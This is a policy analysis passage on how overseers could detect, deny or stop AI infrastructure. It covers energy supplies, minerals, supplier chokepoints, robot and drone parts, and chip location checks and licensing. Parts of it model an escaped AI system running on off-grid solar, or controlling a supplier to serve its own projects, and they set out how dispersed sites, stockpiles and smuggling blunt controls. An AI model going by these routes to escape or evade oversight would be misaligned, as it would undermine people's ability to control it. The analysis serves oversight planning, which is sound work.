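Gas has one advantage over chips for an overseer, because a generator stops soon after its fuel supply does. Project Jupiter, a data centre planned in New Mexico, shows how few people can delay that supply. Its developers want a 17-mile pipeline to deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). The federal government approved a route across 16 miles of public land after a 14-day review, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*. But the state's land commissioner controlled a separate 0.6-mile stretch and refused access twice, most recently in July 2026, according to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request*. In August the state's supreme court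 also halted a hearing on the project's air permit.

Small sites are less exposed to this kind of refusal. A 100-megawatt data centre with gas generators that are 40 per cent efficient burns about 20,000 dekatherms a day, or roughly one road tanker of liquefied gas every hour. Deliveries at that rate are expensive and conspicuous. A site with 1,000 H100s would need a tanker only about every three days, and would look much like any factory that takes fuel deliveries.

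The makers of large gas turbines are another chokepoint. The three main makers are Mitsubishi, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy (ITHome, *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高*). In July, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). These queues delay every buyer, including those an overseer would like to slow down, but they also attract competitors. The Italian company Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

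Smaller machines may be quicker to get. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* cites an industry estimate of 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines, but the Japanese manufacturer Kawasaki says its small and medium turbines are sold out for about five years. Developers who can't wait have bought piston engines, generators on trailers, refurbished industrial turbines and turbines designed for aircraft and warships. A government that wanted to deny generators to a data centre would have to stop sales of all of these, including by second-hand dealers.

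### Small reactors

Small nuclear reactors, which produce up to about 300 megawatts each, would leave an overseer with more control than gas engines would. Their owners need a licence to build and run them, and the fuel comes from a few enrichment and fabrication plants that inspectors already watch. Several newer designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which even fewer plants can supply.

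A reactor could keep running for a long time after its fuel supply was cut off, however. Most reactors run for 18 months to two years between refuellings, and some small designs are meant to run longer. A reactor supplying 100 megawatts needs only two or three tonnes of enriched uranium a year, so an owner could store several years' supply in a small space if regulators allowed it. To stop the reactor sooner, an authority would have to order its operators to shut it down or send people to the site.

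### Solar panels and the land they need

Solar power needs no fuel, but it takes a lot of land. Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 megawatts, enough to run about 77,000 H100s, not counting cooling. In a sunny place, panels produce on average about 25 per cent of their maximum output, so the owner needs 100 / 0.25 = 400 megawatts of panels.

Large American solar plants typically occupy about 2.8 acres per megawatt with fixed panels and 4.2 acres with panels that turn to follow the sun, according to measurements by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. At those rates, 400 megawatts would need about 4.5 square kilometres with fixed panels, which is larger than Central Park in New York, or 6.8 square kilometres with turning panels. The higher figure is more realistic, since fixed panels rarely reach a capacity factor of 25 per cent.

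The data centre also has to run at night. If the panels can't carry the load for 14 hours a day, the batteries must hold at least 1,400 megawatt-hours, or about 280 units the size of a shipping container at 5 megawatt-hours each. Getting through three days with almost no sun would take more than 1,400 units. If average output fell to 15 per cent of the maximum for a few months in winter, the owner would need 667 megawatts of panels on about 11 square kilometres, or a backup generator, which would bring back the need for fuel. The owner could avoid needing most of the batteries by running the chips only in sunshine, but would then need several times as many chips to do the same work, which makes little sense where chips are the scarce input.

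A satellite can easily pick out 7 square kilometres of panels, though solar farms are common and most have nothing to do with AI. An overseer would look for one with a windowless building, rows of batteries and no power line leading away. This search would work less well for small sites. A site with 100 H100s needs about half a megawatt of panels, which take up a little under a hectare and could partly fit on a warehouse roof. Spreading 77,000 chips over 770 such sites would use the same total area, but no single site would look unusual.

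Solar panels last for decades and batteries for ten years or more, so an overseer who stopped sales of both would hardly affect sites that already had them. Both are made mainly in China, and this concentration may give an authority some control over new sites. To shut down an existing site, somebody would usually have to go there and disconnect the equipment, unless its makers had kept remote access to the electronics.

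Solar power also weakens the physical-barrier argument more than any other supply. An AI system trying to survive without people would struggle to maintain a national grid or 620 engines that regularly need oil and spare parts. A solar site needs much less work, mostly cleaning and occasionally replacing faulty electronics. The batteries and chips would still need replacing.

### Mines and smelters

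All this equipment contains metals from a limited number of places. Gas turbines, for example, contain cobalt, yttrium, hafnium and rhenium in their heat-resistant alloys and coatings. Miners can only dig where there is ore, so a mine can't move to escape attention. A large new mine often takes more than fifteen years to go from discovery to production.

Mining can also be done on a small scale, however. Tens of millions of people work in artisanal mines, digging with hand tools or simple machines. Artisanal miners in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo supply much of the world's tantalum, a metal used in small electronic components. The pits are visible in satellite images, but the ore is difficult to trace because traders buy it in sacks and mix the output of many pits. Tagging schemes are meant to solve this by sealing each sack near the mine, but a corrupt official or trader can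 put a genuine tag on ore from somewhere else. United Nations investigators reported at the end of 2024 that smugglers had taken at least 150 tonnes of Congolese tantalum ore into Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production.

Rules on "conflict minerals" (tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold that may finance armed groups) rely heavily on smelters and refiners. Manufacturers' reports name about 350 of these plants worldwide, far fewer than the mines that supply them or the companies that use their metal. A 2010 American law requires listed companies to report on such minerals from Congo and its neighbours, and a European regulation has placed similar duties on importers since 2021. Under the main industry scheme, auditors visit the smelters and check where they bought their ore.

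The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that the American rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo. It linked the rule to a spread of violence around small gold mines, partly because gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three metals. A person with a furnace and some chemicals can refine gold in a workshop, while separating tantalum from its ore takes an industrial chemical plant. Auditing a few hundred plants therefore misses a larger share of the gold than of the tantalum. If small, cheap equipment could process other metals, those metals would become as hard to control as gold.

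These audits also trace metal in the wrong direction for AI oversight. They check where a smelter's ore came from, but denying metal to a secret chip factory would require knowing where the smelter's output went. After refining, the metal passes through traders and parts makers into thousands of products, and no comparable scheme tracks it there.

### Who refines the metals

Refining is much more concentrated by country than the number of plants suggests. These rounded figures for 2024 come from the International Energy Agency and, for gallium, the US Geological Survey.

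| Material | Relevant uses | Largest refiner and its share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power electronics, optical links | China, about 99% |
| Battery-grade graphite | Batteries | China, over 90% |
| Rare earths for magnets | Motors, generators, robots | China, about 90% |
| Cobalt | Batteries, turbine alloys | China, nearly 80% |
| Lithium | Batteries | China, about 70% |
| Copper | Wiring, transformers | China, about 45% |
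| Nickel | Batteries, alloys | Indonesia, just over 40% |

China has used this position. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production within weeks. Its earlier ban on antimony exports to the United States was easier to evade, since American imports from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply afterwards. A government that wanted to limit AI worldwide through these metals would need the agreement of China, which has its own AI developers.

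Minerals are also a poor way to restrict chips, because chips contain so little material. As estimated in the previous section, 10,000 AI chips need about 200 wafers, which weigh around 25 kilograms in total. A few specialised suppliers might be able to withhold the extremely pure silicon that chips require, but a buyer could store enough for years in a cupboard. The panels and batteries for a 100-megawatt site weigh tens of thousands of tonnes, so their makers depend much more on a steady supply of minerals. An AI system building many robots would also depend on one, at least once it had used up the scrap from existing cars and electronics.

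### Which functions survive

| | Seeing | Denying | Stopping | Delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Strong | Strong before connection | Strong once backup fuel runs out | Years for large sites |
| On-site gas | Strong for large plants, weak for single engines | Moderate, through air permits, pipelines and turbine makers | Strong for piped gas, weaker for tankers | Years for large turbines, less for engines |
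| Small reactors | Strong | Strong, through licences and fuel | Slow through fuel, quick through the operator | Years |
| Solar with batteries | Strong for large sites, weak below about a megawatt | Weak, except through manufacturers | Weak without visiting the site | Short |
| Minerals | Good up to the refinery, poor beyond it | Strong against large industries, weak against small chip projects | None | Long for new mines, short for users of stocks or scrap |

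When a site's owner leaves the grid, the overseer's ability to stop the site suffers most. An overseer with satellites and permit records can still see a large off-grid data centre, and may be able to keep it from opening, but has no quick way to turn it off if it runs on sunlight. A government could prepare for this by making permits for large off-grid sites conditional on installing the same shutoff equipment that Texas requires of large grid users. It would need to set this condition before construction, since an existing permit may be hard to change. The condition would not affect owners who never apply for a permit, and the smallest sites may not need one.

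## Control over the makers of units and parts

When an activity has too many users to regulate one by one, an overseer can turn to the companies that make the units, or to those that supply the parts, machines and materials. A maker can tell the overseer who is buying, and can refuse to fill an order. For example, a warehouse owner may not need a permit to cover the roof with solar panels, but still has to buy the panels. Similarly, auditors visit smelters instead of mines, and an authority worried about small chip factories could begin with the company that sells the factories.

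### What makes a supplier a chokepoint

Whether the suppliers of a part are a chokepoint depends on how many there are, how long a buyer would need to replace them, what stocks and substitutes the buyer has, and which government's law the suppliers must obey. ASML is a strong chokepoint by all of these measures, since no competitor could soon replace it and the Dutch government has been willing to restrict its exports. Suppliers of parts for basic uranium centrifuges are a weak chokepoint, because builders need few parts that any supplier controls.

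If a buyer has enough of a part to last s months and needs r months to find another source, cutting off the supply causes a shortage of r − s months, or none if s is larger than r. Suppose a robot maker keeps three months' supply of gears, and a new gear factory would take 18 months to start production. A sudden cut-off would stop the robot maker for 15 months. If it had seen the cut-off coming and bought a year's supply, it would stop for six months. An overseer therefore does better to act without warning, which is hard for a government that has to consult industry before it changes its export rules.

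The overseer also has to know where the parts end up. Many makers sell through wholesalers and know little about their customers, who may know just as little about them. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, cites an American survey of 200 circuit-board makers, 44 per cent of which couldn't tell whether their products contained chips made in China.

### Solar panels and batteries

China's share of solar and battery production is generally larger at the earlier stages. The figures below come from the International Energy Agency's *Supply chain risks and industrial competitiveness* and *Recent trends*. Some measure what Chinese factories could make and others what they supplied, so they aren't exactly comparable.

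| Stage | China's share in 2024 | Projected share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules (finished panels) | 80% of supply | Over 70% |
| Solar wafers and polysilicon | 90% of supply | Over 80% |
| Solar wafers alone | 95% of capacity | No figure given |
| Battery supply chain as a whole | 80% of capacity | No figure given |
| Battery anode materials | 97% of capacity | No figure given |

The IEA also calculated what would happen if each industry lost its largest exporter, which is usually China. For most of the technologies it examined, factories elsewhere could in theory have made most of the finished products that the rest of the world wanted in 2024. But each supply chain had at least one earlier step where factories elsewhere could have met less than a quarter of demand. A country with plenty of solar panel factories could therefore still be unable to make many panels.

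No single company could stop a buyer from getting these units and parts. In most of these industries the largest company owns between 5 and 20 per cent of world capacity, so buyers could usually replace it. This is especially easy now, because factories in 2024 could make more than twice as many solar panels and three times as many battery cells as the world needed, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*. The ten biggest solar manufacturers lost a combined $4.5 billion in 2024, so they would very likely have accepted a customer whom a competitor had refused. Only the Chinese government could make nearly all of them refuse at once.

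Even the Chinese government would find it much easier to cut off panel supplies to a country than to a single hidden data centre. The 100-megawatt site in the previous section needs about 400 megawatts of panels. The world installed roughly 600 gigawatts in 2024, so the order would be less than a thousandth of that total, and the owner could split it among several wholesalers. To block it, the government would need records of who bought the panels at every resale.

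Buyers are also trying to depend less on imports. American tariffs and tax credits raised domestic production of solar modules, as a share of demand, by 40 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, and the IEA expects the United States to make nearly all the modules it needs by 2030. But a country that makes more of its own units can become more dependent on imported parts. The European Union's net imports of battery cells from China are projected to fall from about half of its demand in 2025 to a quarter in 2035. Over the same period, its dependence on Chinese cathodes, one of the main components of a cell, is projected to rise from about 15 to 45 per cent.

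### Robots and their gears

A robot's motor spins fast but weakly. A reducer is a set of precision gears that turns this into slow, strong movement, and a humanoid robot needs one at each major joint. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière compared world production of each robot part with the number that one robot needs, in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI. They found that reducers were the scarcest. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers, one of the three main types, each year. A fairly simple humanoid uses six of them, so this is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, a second type, because factories make 2 million a year and each robot uses four.

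Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so production could grow roughly thirtyfold before reaching this limit. The real limit is lower, because the calculation assigns every reducer to humanoids and none to the 570,000 robotic arms that manufacturers build each year. More capable hands would lower it further. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Simpler grippers would avoid much of that increase and may be good enough for warehouse work.

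The reducer shortage would slow robot makers, but it wouldn't give an overseer much control. Japanese companies have long made these parts and Chinese manufacturers now compete with them, so an authority in one country can't decide who gets them. More suppliers could also enter the market fairly quickly, because reducers need precision of micrometres rather than the nanometres needed for advanced chips, and they can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand soared, they think output could grow tenfold to thirtyfold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

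New factories also take time to build. A Chinese company with unlimited money could probably build a robot factory in six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes at least two years, but an American company might convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about ten square kilometres of floor space, equivalent to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière conclude that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the factories, and largely leave out the help robots could give in building more robots.

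An overseer would see an expansion on this scale coming, because a million humanoids need 6 million planetary reducers, or two years of present world output. But a secret project that wanted 10,000 robots would need only 60,000 reducers, or 2 per cent of a year's output, and could spread its orders among several makers. Tracking reducer orders is therefore a much better way to detect a robot industry than to detect a group with enough robots to staff a few buildings.

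### Ukraine's drones

Small attack drones don't need purpose-built factories, so they are a harder test of upstream control. Ukraine made an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and more than 2.2 million in 2024, according to RUSI, a British defence research institute. Most were FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The number of manufacturers grew from an estimated seven to more than 500 over the same period, according to the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*. Many began as tiny workshops that sold directly to army brigades. An enemy trying to stop production by bombing factories would have had hundreds of sites to hit.

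The drone parts came from far fewer places. Ukrainian companies assembled 95 per cent of the drones that the defence ministry supplied in 2024, but about 89 per cent of the imported parts, by value, came from China in the first months of that year. China's share of drone-related imports had been 97 per cent in the first year of the war, according to the American think tank FDD (2025).

China restricted exports of large drones in June 2023 and began requiring licences for some engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment that September. On 1 September 2024 it also restricted flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras, which are the ordinary parts of a small drone (CSIS, *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*). The restrictions officially applied to Russia as well as Ukraine.

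Some components had tripled in price for Ukrainian manufacturers by early 2024. Of 30 manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute surveyed, 12 reported delays in deliveries from China. Companies bought through intermediaries in Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, which one chief executive said took longer but added only 1 or 2 per cent to the price. Production kept rising. Drone makers therefore coped with partial restrictions, but China never imposed a complete embargo, so it is unclear what they would do if supplies stopped. A Pentagon official quoted by The Kyiv Independent thought China could shut down the drone industry worldwide for a year.

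Ukraine has since become less dependent on China, though it is hard to say by how much. China's direct share of imported parts fell to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 28 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, according to the Snake Island Institute and ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026). But many parts that customs officers record as Polish or Czech were probably made in China, and 29 of the 30 surveyed manufacturers still imported something from there. The customs data may also be incomplete. They show $135 million of drone parts for 2024, or about $60 per drone, which looks low for machines that cost several hundred dollars and were made mostly of imported parts.

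The remaining dependence is mostly further upstream. The Ukrainian company Motor-G started mass production of drone motors in December 2024 and was soon making nearly 100,000 a month, about 6 per cent of what Ukraine would need to meet the government's target of 400,000 four-motor drones a month. Motor-G imports its magnets, copper wire and motor-winding machines, largely from China. Another company, Vyriy, tried to build a drone entirely from local parts and found local versions of most of them, but still had to use Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics.

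China makes about 90 per cent of the world's sintered neodymium magnets, the type used in drone motors, according to the CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. Each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so 2.2 million drones with four motors each need 44 to 132 tonnes. That is less than 0.05 per cent of the 300,000 tonnes of magnets that China made in 2024, and a few shipping containers could carry a year's supply. An embargo that cut off carmakers' supply might therefore do little to stop a determined drone maker, who could afford to smuggle the small quantity needed or pay ten times the normal price for magnets from elsewhere.

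Customers can also buy the supplier or the production lines. The founder of one Ukrainian drone company was negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese motor factory, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory. Another Chinese manufacturer told Vyriy that it suddenly had spare motors because its main Russian customer had bought production lines and moved them to Russia. An export ban on finished motors would no longer have affected that customer. To last, an upstream control has to cover the machines that make the parts as well as the parts.

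### Stock and flow

Cutting off suppliers stops the flow of new units, but how fast the existing stock then shrinks depends on how long the units last. If units fail at random and last L years on average, about 1/L of those still working fail each year, and the share left t years after supplies stop is

e^(−t/L)

AI chips last about five years by the lower estimate used earlier, batteries perhaps ten, and solar panels about 25. An attack drone flies only once if it hits its target, so the table uses an assumed average life of one month.

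| Unit | L | Left after one year | Left after five years | Time until half are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 1 month | Almost none | None | 3 weeks |
| AI chip | 5 years | 82% | 37% | 3.5 years |
| Battery | 10 years | 90% | 61% | 7 years |
| Solar panel | 25 years | 96% | 82% | 17 years |

Upstream control could do less to AI than Ukraine's experience suggests. An army loses its drones within weeks, so a shortage of motors affects it almost at once. The owner of a data centre could lose its supplier and notice little for a year.

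The formula may even overstate the early losses, because real machines fail more often as they age, and most units in a fast-growing industry are new. Suppose the number of chips has doubled every year and each chip lasts exactly five years. Only about 3 per cent would be in their last year when supply was cut off, so about 97 per cent would still be working a year later. Losses would then speed up, and all the chips would be gone five years after the cut-off.

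A cut-off is much better at preventing growth. If the stock of chips would otherwise have doubled in a year, stopping supplies leaves 82 per cent of the original number instead of 200 per cent, which is about 60 per cent fewer chips. That could matter a great deal to governments trying to slow a race between developers. It matters less if a dangerous system is already running and doesn't need to grow. A system that started with 10,000 chips and could manage on 1,000 would have 5 × ln(10) years, or about eleven and a half, before it ran short. The formula becomes unreliable over such a long period, however, because old chips wear out.

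Smuggling makes this worse for the overseer. If F new units still get through each year and each lasts L years, the stock settles at F × L instead of falling to zero. With chips that last five years, smugglers who brought in 1,000 a year could keep 5,000 running indefinitely. The same number of smuggled solar panels, which last 25 years, would sustain a stock of 25,000. An overseer choosing which supplier to control should therefore prefer one whose product wears out quickly and is hard to replace. For a data centre, that means chip makers rather than panel makers.

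### The leverage of whoever controls the supplier

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments use such positions. It argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by joining the hubs others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. American officials used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

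Control over parts makers can let an overseer see who is buying parts and block sales, but blocking sales can make buyers harder to see. When China restricted drone parts, Ukrainian companies turned to intermediaries, so customs records became less reliable for tracking who was buying what. An overseer who wants to keep watching buyers therefore has a reason to refuse them only rarely.

The theory fits payment systems better than factories. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with thousands of other banks, while a carmaker that stops buying Chinese magnets needs only one other manufacturer. China leads in finishing magnets in large part because environmental rules and capital costs pushed the work out of other countries about two decades ago. Those countries could bring it back if somebody paid for it, and the events of 2025 gave governments a strong reason to pay.

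### The rare-earth controls of 2025

In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for magnets as well as the rare earths in them. Each shipment could wait weeks for approval, and the rules stopped some foreign car factories. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. The Snake Island Institute reports that some defence companies were offered samarium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets, at sixty times its usual price. Magnet exports had largely recovered by August as China issued more licences. In October China announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce.

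China's magnet suppliers met most of the test's conditions. They made nearly all the magnets, few customers had large stocks, and weaker types of magnet couldn't replace them in small motors. The main doubt was how long customers would need to replace these suppliers, which seems to be several years. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for the two rare earths most important for magnets. The company's new factory should bring its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, but it isn't due to open until 2028, and China already makes thirty times as much. A large Norwegian mine isn't expected to reach full production before 2030.

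Governments have also tried to guarantee demand for suppliers outside China. A Pentagon drone-buying programme has required magnets, motors and battery packs to come from outside China since August 2026, according to LB.ua (2026), although magnet makers may use Chinese raw material until 2027. In April 2026, however, the European Union let Ukraine spend European loans on drones with more foreign parts than EU rules allowed, because European and Ukrainian companies couldn't supply enough in time. CNA's *China’s grip on drone components complicates Europe’s defence self-reliance* says these parts reportedly include Chinese ones. One Ukrainian manufacturer told ABC News that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount.

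It is too early to say how far these efforts will weaken China's position. Production became more concentrated between 2020 and 2024, when the three largest producers of copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths raised their combined share from about 82 to 86 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum. But a government can do better when it has no choice. During the Second World War, after Japan captured most of the plantations that supplied natural rubber, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years. A chokepoint that lasts four years might be enough for an overseer who needs to keep a dangerous industry from growing, if the time is put to use, but it would be a poor basis for permanent control.

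Cutting off supplies also hurts the country that does it. China exported more than $165 billion of clean-energy equipment in 2025, and its factories increasingly rely on foreign buyers. A one-month halt in Chinese battery exports would also cost carmakers elsewhere about $17 billion in lost output, and the same halt in solar exports would cost module factories outside China about $1 billion, according to the IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* (2026). A government might accept such costs to win a trade dispute or a war, but it is less likely to accept them because somebody suspects that a few customers are running dangerous AI systems.

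### Rival states and automated suppliers

A rival that controls a chokepoint can make AI harder to oversee. In a truce, China suspended its wider rare-earth controls and the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The rule would have made it harder for blacklisted Chinese firms to buy chips and other technology through subsidiaries. China had used its control of the magnet supply to loosen American control over technology exports, and could do so again.

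If both governments wanted to stop an escaped AI system, the division of supplies would be less of a problem. The system would need chips as well as batteries and motors, so either government could withhold parts it needed. Limiting AI developers in general is harder because, under an agreement that relied on suppliers, each side would have to share sales records that reveal much about its industry and armed forces.

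Control over suppliers also depends on someone at the supplier carrying out the overseer's orders. At present, suppliers need many human workers. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would employ between 40,000 and 120,000 people on Denain and Rivière's estimates, and some of them would notice if thousands of robots left for an unknown address. If AI systems ran the factories, took the orders and kept the sales records, an overseer asking for a list of customers would be relying on the systems it was supposed to check. Having only one company make a vital part would then be dangerous, because an AI system that controlled the company could supply its own projects and refuse everyone else.

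People could keep some independent control by checking materials instead of records. Inspectors could compare the tonnes of magnets entering a motor factory with the number of motors reaching known customers. A large gap would suggest that motors had gone elsewhere. Customs officers could do the counting, so nobody would need to trust the factory's own computers. The method would miss small diversions, because every factory has scrap and counting errors. If inspectors could account for 98 per cent of the reducers made in a year, the missing 2 per cent would still be enough for the 10,000 robots in the earlier example.

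## Controls built into each unit

Inspectors who count magnets and gears can miss a small diversion, and a sales ban doesn't affect machines that customers already own. An overseer could avoid both problems if the maker built a control into every unit before selling it. If a chip can prove its location, it can do so whether it is installed alone or with 100,000 others, so the number of sites matters much less.

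A control built into an AI chip is called a hardware-enabled mechanism, and it lets an authority verify or limit the chip's use. Chips are harder to locate and stop when owners spread them over many sites. Location verification would help an overseer locate them, and offline licensing would help stop them.

### Location verification

A server at a known place can prove that a chip is nearby if the chip replies quickly enough, because no signal travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it, and sends back the result. The server times the exchange and uses a matching public key to confirm that the right chip replied. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time.

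If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the distance d between server and chip satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so the limit is about 1,000 kilometres if the signal travels by fibre all the way. Only the 1,500-kilometre limit is certain, because part of the route might use radio links, which are faster than fibre.

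Either figure would rule out mainland China if the server were in Singapore, but not if it were in Seoul, which is only about 950 kilometres from Beijing. A reply to Seoul within 2 milliseconds would put the chip within 300 kilometres of the city, which would rule out China but not North Korea.

Winding cable routes and slow equipment add time, so a chip can easily seem farther away than it is. An honest owner with a poor connection might fail the test, so the authority needs servers near the places where chips are allowed. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

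The method shows roughly where a chip is but not which building it is in or what it is computing. A chip that stops replying may be broken, unplugged or smuggled. If chips last five years on average, about 18,000 of every 100,000 would fail and stop replying each year, and somebody would have to check that they were really scrap. With a chip registry, the authority would at least know which owner to ask.

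Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does a basic version of this, combining network delays with other data from the customer's servers to estimate where its GPUs are. PC Guide reports that it is about as accurate as guessing a location from an internet address, which usually gives the right country. The tool was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia began requiring it from newer cloud companies outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covered more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

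### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip would need a regularly renewed permit to run at full speed. To renew the permit, the chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and returns it with an allowance for a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, then adds the allowance to its balance. Each computation reduces the balance. Each permit works only once and on only one chip. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, because its owner can carry the permit to it on a memory stick.

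In one scheme that Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the balance reaches zero. The engineer James Petrie proposes another design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Without a valid permit, the blocks would introduce faults until the chip became useless. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

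Licensing would let an overseer stop chips that have already been sold, which a sales ban can't do. A chip may last five years, but if every permit covers 30 days of full use, a chip in constant use would stop within a month after the authority stops issuing permits. The chip would need constant resupply, like the drones in Ukraine. Shorter permits would let the authority stop chips sooner, but a breakdown at the licensing office would then also stop honest users sooner.

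### How mature the two proposals are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. "Near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Timed location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in strongly tamper-resistant hardware | Requires research and development |
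| Licensing built on the security functions of existing chips | Near-term |
| Licensing that could withstand a state with physical access to the chip | Requires research and development |
| Political agreement to remote shutdown | Speculative |

The ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings suggest that location checks are much closer to general use. Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop the built-in metering that licensing relies on, and the new chips would take about another four years to become widespread. If development started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

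### American proposals to track chips

American export rules apply mainly when a chip is sold, but smuggling often happens later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that diversion occurred "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

Congress has been considering a remedy since 15 May 2025, when eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) says the bill would require chipmakers to build location verification into AI chips before exporting them. It also reports that Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, had planned to go further by preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. That would have been much closer to offline licensing.

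The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026. It wouldn't force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch, and the commerce secretary could waive some of its requirements, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but counts periodic on-site audits as one. The law could therefore take full effect without adding anything to a chip. Rehman also argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move things beforehand.

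The industry has opposed even this version. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia staff told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests that country-level checks work for cooperative customers, but nobody has shown publicly that they work at scale when owners try to falsify their chips' location.

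By early December 2026 the bill was still not law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that congressional negotiators were considering parts of it for the annual defence bill, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions of some kind. Nvidia's new requirement is company policy, which Nvidia could change.

### Solar inverters

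Solar power shows how built-in control can work when millions of people own the units. An inverter turns a panel's direct current into the alternating current the grid uses, and most new ones connect to the internet so that their makers can monitor and update them. In 2015 the American company Enphase remotely changed the settings of about 800,000 small inverters on the Hawaiian island of Oahu in a single day, because the local utility needed them to cope better with grid disturbances.

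In November 2024 some owners of inverters made by the Chinese company Deye, in the United States and elsewhere, found that their machines had stopped working and displayed a message that the inverter wasn't allowed in their country. Reuters later confirmed the shutdown through three people familiar with it, but couldn't establish how many machines were affected. The apparent cause was a commercial dispute with Sol-Ark, which sells Deye's machines in the United States under its own brand. Deye reportedly blamed an automatic check on whether each unit was authorised for its market. If so, a company had protected a sales territory with the same kind of region locking that some people propose for AI chips.

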